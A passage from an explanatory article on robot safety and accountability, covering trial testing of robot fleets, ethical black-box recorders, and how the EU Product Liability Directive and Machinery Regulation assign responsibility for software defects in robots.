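A trial with a few robots is a good way to find common errors. Ten robots that each make 100 decisions a day make 30,000 in a month. If none of these is wrong, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 10,000. However, ten robots from the imaginary fleet would meet only about two emergencies a year. They would probably meet none during the month, so here too the manufacturer needs to rehearse emergencies, or the trial could easily miss an update that had disabled the ethical layer.

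If a robot hurts someone, investigators need to know what it sensed, decided and did. In 2017 Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed giving robots an *ethical black box*, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes what the box should record, including sensor readings, motor commands, joint positions and the AI's high-level decisions, all with the date and time.

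Because a recorder's storage is limited, new records overwrite old ones. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while one in a car may keep as little as 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is enough for many collisions, but a nurse might not discover until morning that a care robot had not responded to a fall. The robot could save a permanent copy whenever it detected an accident, but that would not help if the fault had kept it from detecting the fall. A care robot's recorder therefore needs to keep at least a full night of data.

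Charisi and colleagues consider it crucial to also record the ethical governor's internal states, so that investigators can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision. To trace Walter's inaction to a threshold of 2.0, investigators would need the scores, the threshold and the command that reached the motors.

In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues published a draft standard for robot data recorders, which are meant to be used for near misses as well as accidents. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends recording the human operator's behaviour too, which is especially useful if the robot refers difficult decisions to people. A recorder in a care home could store hours of video from bedrooms, and Charisi and colleagues left open how to protect privacy.

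### Who answers for a bug

Two new European Union laws affect who is responsible for a robot's software. One governs compensation for harm, and the other sets conditions a machine must meet before a company can sell it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected this date from 9 December. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the directive, and the previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

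The new Directive treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that a programmer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under this definition, a company could be liable for a medicine robot that ignored an unconscious patient, whether the cause was a mistyped comparison sign or a bad definition of refusal.

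When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how it may change by learning after it is sold. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A robot sold to protect people could therefore count as defective if its ethical layer was disabled, even if the robot only stood still.

Bugs are hard for outsiders to prove, and the European Union's rules partly allow for this:

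- Once a claim is plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it has. If it does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

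The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Records from an ethical black box could help either side. A company that kept no records would have little to disclose but would find it harder to show that its robot had worked properly.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence for defects in software under its control, including updates, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It also owes the injured person the same amount even if someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be unlikely to cover a reversed sign that one simple test exposes, and member states can limit it.

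The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not every harm that an ethical layer might be designed to prevent. For example, the patient whose robot keeps feeding her against her will might have no claim under the Directive if she suffers no injury, although other laws might protect her.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets the conditions for selling machines. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, explains that machines must meet the health and safety requirements in the Regulation's Annex III. The main rules apply from 20 January 2027, six days later than first printed, because of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old and new rules, according to DGUV's *Regulation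 (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers. The Regulation excludes motor vehicles, so a driverless car needs approval under other laws. It also excludes research machines in temporary laboratory use.

Some machine-learning software needs an outside check before sale. According to the European Parliament's summary of the Regulation, an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This might include an ethical layer if it keeps people safe and its behaviour changes as it learns. Hand-written rules would not need assessment on that basis.

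The Regulation may also affect how manufacturers document ordinary code. Van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software company Solid Sands, interprets it as making software a traceable part of the evidence that a machine is safe. In his view, manufacturers must also show that their compilers, which turn code into instructions for the computer, work correctly. A compiler can change numerical results in ways that are invisible in the original code. His company has a commercial interest in this interpretation.

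The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instructs the European Commission to add further health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives the deadline as 2 August 2028 and notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. A company designing a robot with a learned ethical layer in 2026 may therefore have to meet requirements that do not exist yet.
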